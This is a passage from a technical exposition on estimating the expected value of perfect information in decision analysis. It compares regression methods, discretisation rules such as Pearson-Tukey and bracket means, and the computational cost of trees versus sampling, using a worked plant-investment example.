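Heath and colleagues compared binning, Sadatsafavi's cuts, splines, Gaussian processes and nested sampling on a model of influenza vaccination with two options and 28 uncertain inputs. All five methods ranked the same two inputs highest. Knowing the probability of infection was worth £1.06 by nested sampling, £1.11 by splines and £1.15 by binning. Splines, binning and cuts took less than a hundredth of a second per input, the Gaussian process two to four seconds, and nested sampling about 55 minutes.

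They conclude that the methods gave roughly the same results, but binning gave higher values on average than splines for the inputs that hardly matter. For the 16 inputs with nested sampling estimates below 10p, the average was 16p by binning and 4p by splines. The nested estimates are an imperfect standard too, since they never fall below 6p, even for inputs where the other methods give zero. This probably reflects the upward bias of the inner loop.

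A second model of fluid treatment for children with severe malaria had four options and nine inputs. Sadatsafavi's method did badly because four options make six pairs to check for changes of decision. For a group of four inputs, splines with every interaction took 184 seconds and differed from the nested value by more than one standard error, while the Gaussian process took 85 seconds. Heath and colleagues recommend splines for small groups and Gaussian processes for groups of more than about four inputs.

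That advice is now the default in standard software. The voi package, by Jackson and Heath, uses splines for up to four inputs and a Gaussian process for more, according to its manual page *Calculate the expected value of partial perfect information from a decision-analytic model*. The package also offers binning, Sadatsafavi's cuts, regression trees for large groups of inputs, and a faster approximation to the Gaussian process from *Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations* (2016). To save time, it estimates the lengths δ_j from at most 250 draws by default, which Heath and colleagues warn may be too few for complex models.

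Recent work treats regression as the normal method. Benetti, Baio and Heath use it in two 2026 papers on the value of imperfect studies, *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* and *Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*. They simulate a study's data for each draw and regress the payoff on a summary of that data, whereas partial EVPI would regress it on the input itself.

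The method has also spread beyond health. *Coverage-Aware Break-Even Conditions for Polymeric Membrane-Based Water Reuse in Arid Urban Systems* (2026) replaces each input's values with their ranks, then fits spline surfaces to estimate the value of perfect information about groups of inputs. Knowing an input's rank is as good as knowing its value, and ranks are evenly spread, which makes a skewed input easier to fit.

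The implementation in the decisionSupport package for R (Luedeling and Schiffers 2025, *R/empirical_EVPI.R*) is less general. It smooths the payoff against one input, weights the curve by a normal density and measures the areas above and below zero. If the project is worth doing on present knowledge, the area below zero is the value of the information. But the weights are wrong when the input is not normal. Averaging the fitted values over the draws would avoid assuming a normal distribution, because the draws already occur with the right frequencies.

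### Fits that are too flexible or too stiff

A regression that is too flexible fits the noise as well as the payoff function. With p coefficients and N draws, the noise adds on average p/N times its variance to the variance of the fitted values. For the plant, the noise has variance 16, so the fitted values have a variance of about 9 + 16p/N instead of 9. Nested sampling with J inner draws gave a variance of 9 + 16/J, so a regression with p coefficients has roughly the upward bias of an inner loop with N/p draws. With 1,000 draws, a straight line, which has two coefficients, corresponds to 500 inner draws, and a hundred bins correspond to ten. A curve with as many coefficients as draws passes through every payoff, so the result is an estimate of total EVPI.

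Splines usually do better than this count suggests, because penalties on wiggly curves reduce the effective number of coefficients. The danger is greatest for groups of inputs in small samples. Heath and colleagues had reduced the malaria sample to 1,000 draws. For the same four inputs, a web application that limits the number of spline coefficients gave an estimate within one standard error of the nested value.

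A fit that is too stiff usually gives too low a value. With bins, it always does, apart from sampling error, because knowing only which bin X falls in is less information than knowing X and so cannot be worth more. The straight line was also too stiff when it put the value of Y at zero although the payoff depended on Y².

An inflexible fit can also overestimate the value of information. Suppose that building paid e^(X/3), whatever the value of Y. The payoff is always positive, so the firm always builds and information is worthless. The best-fitting straight line is 1.65 + 0.55X, which is negative for X below −3. An analyst who trusted it would conclude that the firm should stay out when demand is low and that learning X was worth £137,000.

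### Checking a fit

The best way to detect a fit that is not flexible enough is to plot the residuals, the payoffs minus the fitted values, against the input of interest. They should average zero at every value of that input. When the payoff is X − 1 + Y²/8 and the fit is a straight line in Y, the residuals average −2 at Y = 0 and +6 at Y = ±8, so the plot shows a clear U. Heath and colleagues take a U or an S shape as a sign that the estimate is probably poor.

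Strong and colleagues also check that the residuals are normal and have constant variance. The manual *Package {voi}* says that neither should matter for the estimate. That is right for the partial EVPI itself, because the formula uses only the mean of the payoff, but unequal variance can still make the reported standard error unreliable. A low R² is no cause for concern. The straight line is exactly the right regression for the plant's payoff, even though X explains only 36% of the variance.

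To detect a fit that is too flexible, the analyst can fit the regression on half of the sample, use it to choose an option in each draw of the other half, and average the actual payoffs of the chosen options. These choices depend on X alone, so their average gain over the baseline option can exceed the partial EVPI only by chance. A much larger gain on the draws used for fitting than on the new ones is a sign of overfitting. For the plant, a straight line gives about 0.76 on both halves. With one draw to a bin, and each new draw taking the decision of its nearest neighbour, the gain is 1.53 on the draws used for fitting and 0.28 on the new ones.

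Holding out draws does not reliably reveal that a regression is too inflexible. In the Y² example, a firm using the flat line would build every time, so the gain is zero in both halves and comparing them shows no problem. The analyst also needs the residual plot.

Repeated samples show how much the estimate varies by chance. The standard errors from voi cover uncertainty about the coefficients but not about whether the regression has the right form. When new model runs would take too long, the analyst can split the existing sample instead, which also gives an estimate of the upward bias. With 50 bins, the plant's 1,000 draws give an average estimate of 0.812. Two samples of 500 draws, each also divided into 50 bins, give an average of 0.860. Halving the draws roughly doubles the bias, so the bias in the full sample is about the difference between these averages, 0.048. Subtracting it from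 0.812 gives 0.764.

Another check is to add an input of random numbers unrelated to the payoff, so that its true value is zero. With 20 bins of 50 draws, the estimated value of this input to the firm is £25,000, and with 100 bins of ten it is £253,000. A real input with an estimate of that size may also be worth nothing, which may be what happened with binning in the vaccine model.

Finally, no partial EVPI can exceed total EVPI, which the analyst can calculate from the same draws. The straight line fitted to e^(X/3) fails this test, because its estimate is £137,000 and the total is zero. Estimates from bins always pass, however badly the analyst chooses the bins, because the highest average payoff in a bin never exceeds the average of each draw's highest payoff. With bins, the warning sign is that several unrelated inputs all have partial EVPIs close to the total EVPI.

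## How accurate the answer is when continuous inputs are cut to a few values

To use a decision tree, an analyst can replace each continuous input with a few values and assign a probability to each, which is called discretisation. Rollback then works again, and the tree may need only a few dozen model runs. But the resulting EVPI contains an error that more computation on the same tree will not reduce. Its size depends largely on where the switching point falls.

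### The common rules

Most rules use three values. The extended Pearson-Tukey rule takes the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the input and gives them probabilities of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. Egon Pearson and John Tukey proposed these weights in 1965 for estimating a mean, and Keefer and Bodily suggested in 1983 that analysts treat the three weighted values as a complete distribution.

Two other rules use the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. One gives them probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the other gives them 25%, 50% and 25%. The 30-40-30 rule comes from a 1972 memo by Roy Swanson of Exxon, which was also about estimating a mean. According to Bickel and colleagues, the consultants who described 25-50-25 in print meant it only for the early stages of an analysis, but many companies now use it without a more careful second step.

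Gaussian quadrature sets N values and their probabilities together, so that the discrete distribution matches the first 2N − 1 moments of the continuous one. The moments of X are the averages of X, X², X³ and so on.

Bracket methods divide the distribution into intervals, often the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. The bracket mean rule represents each interval by its mean, and the bracket median rule by its median. Both rules give each value the probability of its interval.

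For a normal input, all these rules put one value at the mean and the other two at equal distances on either side:

| Rule | Percentiles for a normal input | Probability of each outer value | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Share of the variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson-Tukey | 5, 50, 95 | 0.185 | 1.645 | 100.1% |
| 30-40-30 | 10, 50, 90 | 0.30 | 1.282 | 98.5% |
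| 25-50-25 | 10, 50, 90 | 0.25 | 1.282 | 82% |
| Gaussian quadrature | 4.2, 50, 95.8 | 0.167 | 1.732 | 100% |
| Bracket means | 10.2, 50, 89.8 | 0.25 | 1.271 | 81% |
| Bracket medians | 12.5, 50, 87.5 | 0.25 | 1.150 | 66% |

### Why analysts judge the rules by moments

Suppose that a payoff is a polynomial in one input, v(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … Its expected value is then

E[v(X)] = w₀ + w₁E[X] + w₂E[X²] + …

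which depends on the distribution of X only through its moments. A rule that reproduces the moments therefore gives the right expected payoff. It also gives nearly the right answer for any smooth payoff that a polynomial can approximate closely. With three values, Gaussian quadrature is exact for polynomials up to the fifth power.

The plant with the curved payoff, X − 1 + Y²/8, has an expected payoff of £1 million. Gaussian quadrature gives exactly that and Pearson-Tukey gives £1.002 million, but 25-50-25 gives only £0.64 million because it understates the variance of Y by 18%.

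Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, confirm that analysts typically judge these rules by how well they match the mean, the variance and sometimes higher moments. They tested the rules on about 2,800 distribution shapes that varied in skewness and tail thickness. For bell-shaped distributions with limited range, the average error in the variance was 1.1% for Pearson-Tukey, 7.8% for 30-40-30 and 20% for 25-50-25. Three bracket means reproduced the mean but missed the variance by 22%. Hammond and Bickel concluded that Pearson-Tukey was generally the best existing rule, though none worked well for U-shaped distributions.

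Bickel and colleagues compared the rules with simulation by calculating how many draws a simulation would need to have a 95% chance of estimating a moment more accurately than the rule. For the best rules, they put this number in the tens of thousands in their summary and recommendations, but in the hundreds of thousands in their introduction. The smaller figure is the better rough guide to their detailed results, which vary widely. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the number is 29,499 for Pearson-Tukey's estimate of the mean and 2,781 for its estimate of the second moment. For its estimate of the second moment of a normal distribution, the number is more than a million.

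All these comparisons concern moments, and Bickel and colleagues explicitly exclude payoffs that depend on later decisions. They also warn that a rule can match many moments and still give the wrong probability that the output exceeds zero. Such an error matters for EVPI because EVPI depends on how often and by how much the baseline option falls short of the alternative.

### The kink at the switching point

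With perfect information, the firm gets the larger of V and 0, and the graph of this value has a corner at V = 0. No polynomial has a corner, so the argument for matching moments does not apply to this value.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for two options with a normal payoff difference. As before, let μ ≥ 0 be the mean of the baseline option's advantage, σ its standard deviation, and k = μ/σ. A symmetric three-value rule replaces the normal distribution with three outcomes:

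- μ − qσ, with probability p
- μ, with probability 1 − 2p
- μ + qσ, with probability p

The baseline option is at least as good as the alternative in the second and third outcomes. In the first, it falls short by qσ − μ if k is less than q. EVPI is the expected shortfall, so

discretised EVPI = p(qσ − μ) = pσ(q − k) for k between 0 and q

and zero for larger k. In a single expression, this is pσ·max(0, q − k). The exact value is σL(k). With σ = 1, they compare as follows:

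| | k = 0 | k = 1/3 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact value, L(k)** | 0.399 | 0.254 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| Pearson-Tukey | 0.304 | 0.243 | 0.119 | 0.027 |
| 30-40-30 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 25-50-25 | 0.320 | 0.237 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Gaussian quadrature | 0.289 | 0.233 | 0.122 | 0.039 |
| Bracket means | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Bracket medians | 0.288 | 0.204 | 0.038 | 0 |

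The Pearson-Tukey value is 24% too low when the options are equally good, 43% too high at k = 1 and 9% too low at k = 1.5. The error changes sign because L(k) is a smooth curve that flattens as k increases, while the discretised value is a straight line that falls to zero at k = q. The line crosses the curve twice, at about k = 0.40 and k = 1.48. The analyst therefore can't apply a standard correction without knowing k, and for a normal problem, knowing k would make the tree unnecessary.

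Gaussian quadrature is the best rule for moments, but for the expected value of perfect information it is much less accurate than 30-40-30 at k = 0 and k = 1. At k = 1.5, 30-40-30 gives zero, while Gaussian quadrature at least gives a positive value.

Matching the variance does little to determine EVPI at a single switching point. Any rule with p = 1/(2q²) matches the mean, variance and skewness of a normal distribution. At k = 0, its EVPI is σ/(2q), which is 0.5σ for q = 1, where the middle value has zero probability, and approaches zero as q grows. The correct value, 0.399σ, requires q = 1.25, which matching moments would not give.

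Adding more quadrature values helps only slowly. At k = 0 and σ = 1, Gaussian quadrature gives these results:

| Number of values | EVPI | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | +25% |
| 3 | 0.289 | −28% |
| 4 | 0.444 | +11% |
| 5 | 0.333 | −16% |
| 6 | 0.428 | +7% |
| 7 | 0.352 | −12% |

With seven values, the rule matches every moment up to the thirteenth, but EVPI is still 12% too low. When the number of values is odd, one falls exactly at the switching point and contributes nothing, whereas an even number gives two values that straddle that point and overstates EVPI.

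We can also apply Bickel and colleagues' measure to EVPI instead of moments. Suppose the analyst wants the value of learning X and knows the expected payoff conditional on X. For the original plant, Pearson-Tukey is as accurate as about 6,300 random draws of X. If the plant's expected payoff were zero, it would be as accurate as about 150 draws, and at £3 million, about 200. These differences come only from the change in the switching point, because the rule and the input are the same in all three cases.

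### The plant on a three-value tree

Putting both X and Y on a tree with three values each gives nine end points. The two-valued tree from the beginning has four. Here are their results, in millions of pounds:

| | Learning X | Learning Y | Learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact value** | 0.763 | 1.145 | 1.534 |
| Two values | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| Pearson-Tukey | 0.728 | 1.032 | 1.491 |
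| 30-40-30 | 0.853 | 1.238 | 1.579 |
| 25-50-25 | 0.711 | 1.032 | 1.387 |
| Gaussian quadrature | 0.699 | 0.988 | 1.454 |
| Bracket means | 0.703 | 1.021 | 1.373 |
| Bracket medians | 0.613 | 0.900 | 1.207 |

The two-valued tree has the right means and standard deviations, but its partial values are both 31% too high. Its total is only 2% too low, mostly by luck. If the plant's expected payoff were £3 million, the same tree would give a total of £1 million, 19% more than the true value of £843,000. An analyst who checked only the total for the original plant would have no reason to suspect that the partial values were wrong.

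Every rule correctly ranks Y above X because the discretised partial value, p(qσ − μ), rises with the input's standard deviation. The ranking can still fail when discretised values fall to zero. At an expected payoff of £4 million, learning X (demand) is worth £127,000, but 30-40-30 gives zero because even the low value of X does not change the decision. It gives £338,000 for Y, close to the true £333,000. An analyst using the 30-40-30 tree would drop demand from the research plan, while one using Pearson-Tukey would value learning demand at £173,000.

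Skewed inputs add another error, because a rule with fixed percentiles and symmetric weights may misstate the mean. Bickel and colleagues consider an oil prospect whose reserves are lognormally distributed, with a mean of 90 million barrels and a standard deviation of 118 million. If each barrel is worth $5, the prospect's expected value is $450 million. The Pearson-Tukey rule underestimates this by 1%, 30-40-30 by 5%, 25-50-25 by 11% and bracket medians by 17%.

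Suppose the company could buy this prospect for $420 million. It should buy, but the 25-50-25 tree gives the prospect a value of $401 million, which makes staying out the baseline option. The tree's EVPI is $141 million, fairly close to the true $152 million, so the EVPI alone does not reveal that the baseline option is wrong. For lognormal inputs, Bickel and colleagues recommend discretising the logarithm, which is normally distributed.

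### Bracket means and the switching point

Unlike the other rules, bracket means never overstate the value of learning the input of interest if every option's conditional expected payoff is linear in that input.

To see this, let g_d(x) be the conditional expected payoff of option d, and let x̄_B be the mean of X in bracket B. Since g_d is linear, its value at the bracket mean is its average over the bracket:

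g_d(x̄_B) = E[ g_d(X) | X in B ]

The tree therefore compares the options by their true average payoffs in each bracket. Someone who knows only the bracket must choose one option for the whole of it, while someone who knows X can choose a different option at each value. Hence

max_d g_d(x̄_B) ≤ E[ max_d g_d(X) | X in B ]

Averaging both sides over the brackets gives the tree's first term on the left and the true first term on the right. The definition subtracts the same term from both, because using bracket means leaves the mean of X unchanged. The estimate can therefore be too low but not too high.

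The two sides are equal if the best option doesn't change within any bracket. The estimate is then exact, so two brackets are enough when the decision changes only once. For the plant, the switching point for X is −1, and X falls below it with probability 0.369. The mean of X is −3.06 in the lower bracket and 1.80 in the upper one. The firm stays out in the lower bracket and expects 2.80 from building in the upper one. This gives 0.631 × 2.80 ≈ 1.763, and subtracting 1 gives the exact value of 0.763.

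For the same reason, 25-50-25 brackets are more accurate at some values of k than at others. They are exact at k = 0.674, where the switching point lies on the boundary between the lowest quarter and the middle half. Elsewhere the switching point lies inside a bracket, so the tree applies one choice to the whole bracket even though the best choice differs on either side of that point.

Finding the switching point usually takes most of the calculation needed for partial EVPI. Brackets that work for partial EVPI can also fail for total EVPI. If the firm divides both X and Y at their own switching points of −1, the tree gives the exact partial values for both. But it gives a total EVPI of £1.145 million, which is 25% too low, because with these four end points learning X never changes the decision once the firm knows Y. When the firm knows both inputs, its decision changes along the line X +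 Y = −1, which no rectangular grid of brackets can follow.

The property also depends on linearity. Suppose building pays £(X²/9 − 0.5) million, with X still normal with standard deviation 3. Learning X is worth £179,000, but three bracket means with the usual 25-50-25 split give £250,000. The tree represents the middle bracket by its mean of zero, where building loses £500,000, but the average loss over that bracket is £357,000. The tree therefore overstates what the firm saves by not building.

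### When matching the variance is enough

Moments are sufficient for a different kind of decision. Suppose that someone has to estimate an uncertain quantity θ and pays a penalty equal to the squared error, (θ − a)², where a is the estimate. Without further information, the best estimate is the mean, and the expected penalty is the variance of θ. Someone who knows θ pays nothing. So

total EVPI = Var(θ)

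and, by the same argument,

partial EVPI of X = Var( E[θ | X] )

If the task were to estimate V for the plant, total EVPI would be 25, and partial EVPI would be 9 for X and 16 for Y. Gaussian quadrature would give all three values exactly. Pearson-Tukey would overstate them by 0.1% and 25-50-25 would understate them by 18%, the same as their errors in the variance.

There is no kink here because the options form a continuous range. Expanding the penalty and changing its sign gives the payoff −θ² + 2aθ − a². The first term is the same for every estimate, so it does not affect the choice. The rest is a straight line in θ for each estimate a, and the maximum of these lines at each θ traces the smooth curve θ². With two options there are only two lines, and their maximum has a kink where they cross.

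The two kinds of problem are connected. Suppose V = μ + W, where W has mean zero. If the EVPI of the two-option problem is plotted against μ, including negative values, the area under the graph is half the variance of W, whatever the shape of W's distribution. For a given value w, the baseline option is wrong only when μ lies between 0 and −w. The loss falls linearly from |w| at μ = 0 to zero at μ = −w, so it forms a triangle of area w²/2. Averaging over W gives Var(W)/2.

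The errors of a rule that reproduces the variance therefore cancel over all possible values of μ. This helps an analyst who adds up the value of information over hundreds of projects with widely spread expected payoffs. It doesn't help a firm with one plant, because the firm has only one value of μ.

### Tests on information problems

Few of the published tests measure errors in the value of information directly. Bickel and colleagues describe two from the oil industry. Arild and colleagues compared simulation with discretisation by the 30-40-30 rule, but their comparison could not show which was closer to the truth. The rule's estimate can be too high or too low when the payoff difference is normal, so some disagreement with simulation is expected. Prange and colleagues compared a discretisation with another numerical method and found the discretisation inaccurate.

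A problem with a known answer is a better test of the rules that cut a continuous input to a few values. Hong (2017), in *Managing Geological Uncertainty with Decision Analysis in Reservoir Management*, reports work by Bickel on such problems, where both the prior and the errors in the information were normal. All the rules tested, including Pearson-Tukey, 30-40-30 and 25-50-25, gave significant errors in the value of information. Simulation needed many draws to be accurate.

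In a thesis written at the University of Stavanger, Hong proposes keeping the tree but using many more branches, with values spread evenly across the range of the distribution. Hong calls this a high-resolution probability tree. One test uses the oil well from Bickel's earlier example. The company can commission a seismic survey before drilling, and the correlation between the survey result and the well's true value ranges from 0.70 to 1.00, where 1.00 is perfect information.

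The average error in the value of the survey over these correlations was 3.5% with ten branches and 0.25% with 30. The three-value formula overestimates the value of perfect information about the same well by 7% with Pearson-Tukey and 19% with 30-40-30.

Hong also compared the tree with simulation for a project whose revenue has a mean of $3 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. The available information measures revenue with a standard error of $5 million. The tree needed 20 branches to reach an error of 0.75%, while a simulation that updated the prior by Bayes' rule needed more than 18,000 draws. This is strong evidence for discretising a single uncertain quantity. Hong does not recommend this for a reservoir model with 100 inputs, where 30 branches for each would be unworkable.

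The thesis *Value of information and the accuracy of discrete approximations* compares discretisation rules for risk-neutral and risk-averse decision makers, varying the number of values and the correlation between a well test and the true quantity. It concludes that a tree can be very accurate if the analyst chooses the best rule for the problem. Its warning about putting a decision between two discretised quantities applies to the plant example, where the two quantities need different treatment.

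### Discretising each input for its place in the tree

To value learning X, a decision tree takes the maximum expected payoff across the options at each branch of X. This maximum has a kink where the best option changes, so the result is sensitive to where the branches lie. The tree averages over Y before taking any maximum, so the argument for matching moments holds in full for Y if the payoff is smooth.

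An analyst can use this difference by giving X many branches and Y only a few. For the curved payoff, X − 1 + Y²/8, the analyst might divide X into ten equally likely brackets, each represented by its mean, and give Y the three values of Gaussian quadrature. The resulting tree has 30 end points and gives a value of £0.759 million for learning X, about £4,000 below the exact value. For the original plant, nested Monte Carlo needed about 11 million evaluations to come within £10,000.

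The rule for Y matters even if the analyst keeps X continuous. If the tree represents Y by three bracket means, it understates the average of Y² and makes the plant look less profitable than it is. The value of learning X then comes out at £0.914 million, which is 20% too high.

Bracket means are also better than percentiles for X itself. With exact inner averages, the medians of ten equal slices gave £0.722 million, and the means of the same slices gave £0.759 million. When the payoff is linear, an analyst using bracket means can check whether the brackets are too wide by splitting them. Splitting a bracket can raise the estimate but never lower it, and a large rise shows that the old brackets were too wide.

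This approach resembles Henrion's method, but it replaces the random sample of the other inputs with a few chosen values. With few inputs and a smooth payoff, it needs far fewer model runs. It also removes sampling noise, so the estimated value of information is exactly zero for an input that has no effect on the payoff and is independent of the others. Sorting 1,000 draws into 20 bins gave an estimate of £25,000 for such an input.

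### How much accuracy a decision needs

Even the three-value rules may be accurate enough when the inputs themselves are rough judgements. An expert who can state the standard deviation of demand to within 10% is doing well. If the true standard deviation of X were 3.3 instead of 3, the value of learning X would be £0.876 million, 15% higher. Using Pearson-Tukey for the original plant gives an error of only 5%, so more precise arithmetic may add little.

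The distribution may also contain less information than its smooth curve suggests, because analysts often fit it to just three percentiles from an expert. Simulating from it then gives precise results that depend on a shape the expert never gave. Hammond and Bickel cite two studies from 1980 which found that people assess the 10th and 90th percentiles more accurately than the 5th and 95th. This favours rules that use the less extreme percentiles. Hammond and Bickel calculate new weights for these rules, and the weights depend on whether the quantity has limits at both ends, at one end or at neither.

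The choice of rule still matters when the judgements are imprecise. *Discretization Precision and Assessment Error* (Hammond and Bickel, 2017) compares several rules when the percentiles contain errors, and finds that analysts should use the best rule available, particularly if they want to preserve the variance and higher moments. An error in the percentiles does not cancel the error from the rule, and may add to it.

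How accurate the estimate needs to be also depends on the price of the information. If a demand study for the original plant cost £200,000, every rule in the table would correctly give perfect information about X a value above that price. If it cost £750,000, the exact value would still be slightly above the price, but all the three-value rules except 30-40-30 would lead the firm to reject perfect information, at a loss of only £13,000. The error is more serious when a rule gives valuable information a value of zero, as 30-40-30 does for demand when the plant's expected payoff is £4 million.

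Some newer methods fit the values to the problem instead of using the same percentiles everywhere. *Discretization in decision analysis* (2020), a dissertation from the University of Texas, develops discretisations for specific problems and also studies rules that match the shape of the cumulative distribution instead of its moments. Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Hybrid Models Using Dynamic Discretization*, calculate partial EVPI in models that combine discrete and continuous inputs. In dynamic discretisation, the algorithm refines the intervals as it runs, so the analyst does not have to fix them in advance.

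## How the work grows with the number of inputs

With three values for each input, the plant's tree is small, but only because the plant has two inputs. In a full tree, every path from the root to an end point includes one option and one value of each input. If there are m options and input i has k_i values, the number of end points is

m × k₁ × k₂ × … × k_n

and the analyst has to run the model once for each of them. As Chávez and Henrion point out, this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An extra input with three values triples it, even if that input hardly affects the payoff.

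If the inputs are independent, one set of runs gives total EVPI and every partial EVPI, because moving a chance node ahead of the decision changes the order of the averages and maximums but not the payoffs at the end points.

### A case with 27 options and nine inputs

Chávez and Henrion's evacuation model has 27 courses of action and nine uncertain inputs. A full tree with three values per input has 27 × 3⁹ = 531,441 end points. With five values per input it has 27 × 5⁹ = 52,734,375.

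Sampling the same model with 1,000 draws takes 27,000 runs for total EVPI, because the analyst evaluates all 27 options on every draw. Analytica's formula gives 54,000, but using the same draws for both terms of EVPI halves that. The analyst can then estimate all nine partial EVPIs from the same payoffs with 243 regressions, one for each combination of option and input, and no more model runs.

Nested sampling with 100 outer and 500 inner draws takes 1.35 million runs for each input. Henrion's method, with ten percentiles of each input and 1,000 draws at each percentile, takes 2.7 million for all nine. (The formula in Analytica's documentation is slightly different and gives 2.43 million.)

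| Method | Model runs | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with three values per input | 531,441 | 1 year |
| Tree with five values per input | 52,734,375 | 100 years |
| 1,000 draws, total EVPI | 27,000 | 19 days |
| Regression on the same draws, all nine inputs | no more | – |
| Nested sampling, one input | 1,350,000 | 2.6 years |
| Nested sampling, all nine inputs | 12,150,000 | 23 years |
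| Ten percentiles, all nine inputs | 2,700,000 | 5 years |

So the three-value tree needs fewer runs for everything than nested sampling needs for one input. Its disadvantage is how fast the number grows. Here are the runs per option for total EVPI and every partial EVPI, with the same settings:

| Inputs | Tree, three values | Tree, five values | Regression | Ten percentiles | Nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
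| 2 | 9 | 25 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 125 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 150,000 |
| 6 | 729 | 15,625 | 1,000 | 70,000 | 300,000 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 1,953,125 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 450,000 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 244 million | 1,000 | 130,000 | 600,000 |
| 15 | 14 million | 31 billion | 1,000 | 160,000 | 750,000 |

With two or three inputs, the tree needs far fewer runs than any of the sampling methods. A tree with three values per input needs fewer runs than a 1,000-draw sample for up to six inputs, and fewer than nested sampling for up to twelve.

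The methods differ in accuracy at these settings. For the value of learning X in the plant problem, the typical error is about £210,000 with nested sampling, £80,000 with regression and £50,000 with ten percentiles. The Pearson-Tukey tree is off by £35,000, and regression would need about 5,000 draws to match that. But if the plant's expected payoff were zero, the tree would be off by £284,000, and reducing that error would require more values of X. In the evacuation model, a single partial EVPI would require 1.8 million runs if the input of interest had ten values and each of the other eight inputs had three.

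### Why more inputs need not mean more draws

The average payoff over N independent draws has variance σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the payoff. The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. If the firm splits demand into nine independent inputs and cost into sixteen, each with a standard deviation of 1, the payoff from building still has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, so 1,000 draws estimate total EVPI with the same standard error, £81,000. A tree with three values for each of the 25 inputs would have 847 billion end points for building alone.

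Chávez and Henrion say that, for a given error, the work of Monte Carlo simulation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. This is consistent with the formula, because the computer has to generate 25 random numbers per draw instead of two. An extra input requires more draws only if it makes the payoff more variable. If it doubled the variance, the analyst would need twice as many draws to estimate the expected payoff equally well.

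A tree's end points form a grid that combines every value of each input with every value of the others. A million runs allow 1,000 values per input with two inputs, 100 with three and ten with six. With 20 inputs, they are not quite enough for two values each. The grid also reuses the same values many times. With nine inputs, 19,683 runs cover only three different values of each input, whereas 1,000 random draws give 1,000 values of each.

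For many grid rules, the error falls with the square of the gap between neighbouring values. Halving the error then takes about 1.4 times as many values of each input, which multiplies the number of runs by 2^(n/2) for n inputs. Two inputs need twice as many runs, nine need 23 times as many and 20 need 1,024 times as many. Random sampling needs four times as many runs to halve the error, regardless of the number of inputs, so its error falls faster than the grid's when there are more than four inputs.

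Random draws are also inefficient because they leave clusters and gaps. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace them with sequences of points designed to fill the space evenly without forming a full grid. Fang and colleagues applied this idea to partial EVPI in a decision tree for depression treatments and a Markov model of stroke prevention. It saved a lot of computation when the group of inputs to be learned was large and correlated. Gaussian process regression gave biased estimates in those cases. Regression can therefore still be unreliable when the decision maker would learn many inputs together, regardless of how many the model contains.

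### Trees that are smaller or larger than the formula suggests

Many real trees are asymmetric. With three values per input, the formula gives 18 end points for the plant. Staying out pays 0 whatever X and Y are, so only the nine end points for building require a model run.

The saving is larger in an oil-drilling problem from *Multistage Monte Carlo Method for Solving Influence Diagrams Using Local Computation* (Charnes and Shenoy, 2004). A prospector decides whether to pay for a seismic test, whether to drill, and whether to use a second technique to extract more oil. The test result, the amount of oil and the extra yield each have three possible values. The tree would have 216 end points if every path included all three choices and all three events. It has only 40, because there is no result without a test, no oil without drilling and nothing more to extract from a dry well. The payoffs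 from drilling also do not depend on the test result, so the analyst can calculate ten payoffs once and reuse them, subtracting the cost of the test on paths that include it.

Asymmetry also reduces the amount of sampling. At one stage of Charnes and Shenoy's method, only two of the 12 combinations of drilling, oil and extraction require any draws.

Trees take more work when the inputs are dependent. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the distribution of Y is different on each branch of X. With the Pearson-Tukey rule, the three values of Y are −2.4, 3.3 and 9.0 when X is high, −5.7, 0 and 5.7 when X is at its mean, and −9.0, −3.3 and 2.4 when X is low. The analyst can use this tree to value learning X. But all nine values of Y are different, so if the analyst moves Y to the front, each of its branches has only one value of X. Learning Y then also reveals X, as it does in a Monte Carlo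 sample, and the calculated value of learning Y is the tree's total EVPI of £1.88 million instead of the true £1.73 million.

The analyst could build a second tree that discretises Y first and then X given Y. With nine dependent inputs, that could mean nine trees and 4.8 million runs in the evacuation model. Keeping the same three values of Y on every branch and changing only their probabilities would take fewer runs, if suitable probabilities exist. Sampling avoids the problem because the analyst can draw each input from its distribution given the inputs already drawn, then use regression on any of them.

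### Screening out unimportant inputs

An analyst can shrink a tree by fixing the inputs that hardly matter. If six of the nine inputs in the evacuation model were unimportant, a tree for the other three would need 729 runs with three values per input, or 3,375 with five.

Tappenden, Chilcott and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for expected value of information analysis in complex health economic models*, review ways to find these inputs. One is sequential bifurcation, which tests inputs in groups. The analyst runs the model with every input at its low-payoff level and again with every input at its high-payoff level. If the results differ, the analyst splits the inputs in half, tests which half causes the difference, and keeps splitting the groups that matter. If only one of 64 inputs matters, finding it takes eight runs.

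Sequential bifurcation assumes that the payoff is roughly linear and that the analyst knows which direction of change in each input raises it. Neither assumption holds for the curved payoff X − 1 + Y²/8, so sequential bifurcation would miss the value of learning Y, as would Chávez and Henrion's linear method.

Screening inputs by their influence on the payoff can also pick out the wrong ones. Chávez and Henrion warn that an input may strongly affect the payoff without affecting the choice. For example, if land prices raised the value of building and of staying out by the same amount, they could be the largest source of uncertainty and still not be worth studying. It is therefore better to screen inputs by their influence on the difference between the options' payoffs.

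Small effects can also add up. Suppose the plant's uncertainty came from 100 independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Learning any one of them would be worth only £4,200, but learning all of them would still be worth £1.53 million. An analyst who fixed every input worth less than £5,000 would fix all 100 and conclude that information had no value. With plain sampling, analysts have little reason to fix minor inputs, because leaving them uncertain requires no extra draws.

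### Slow models and emulators

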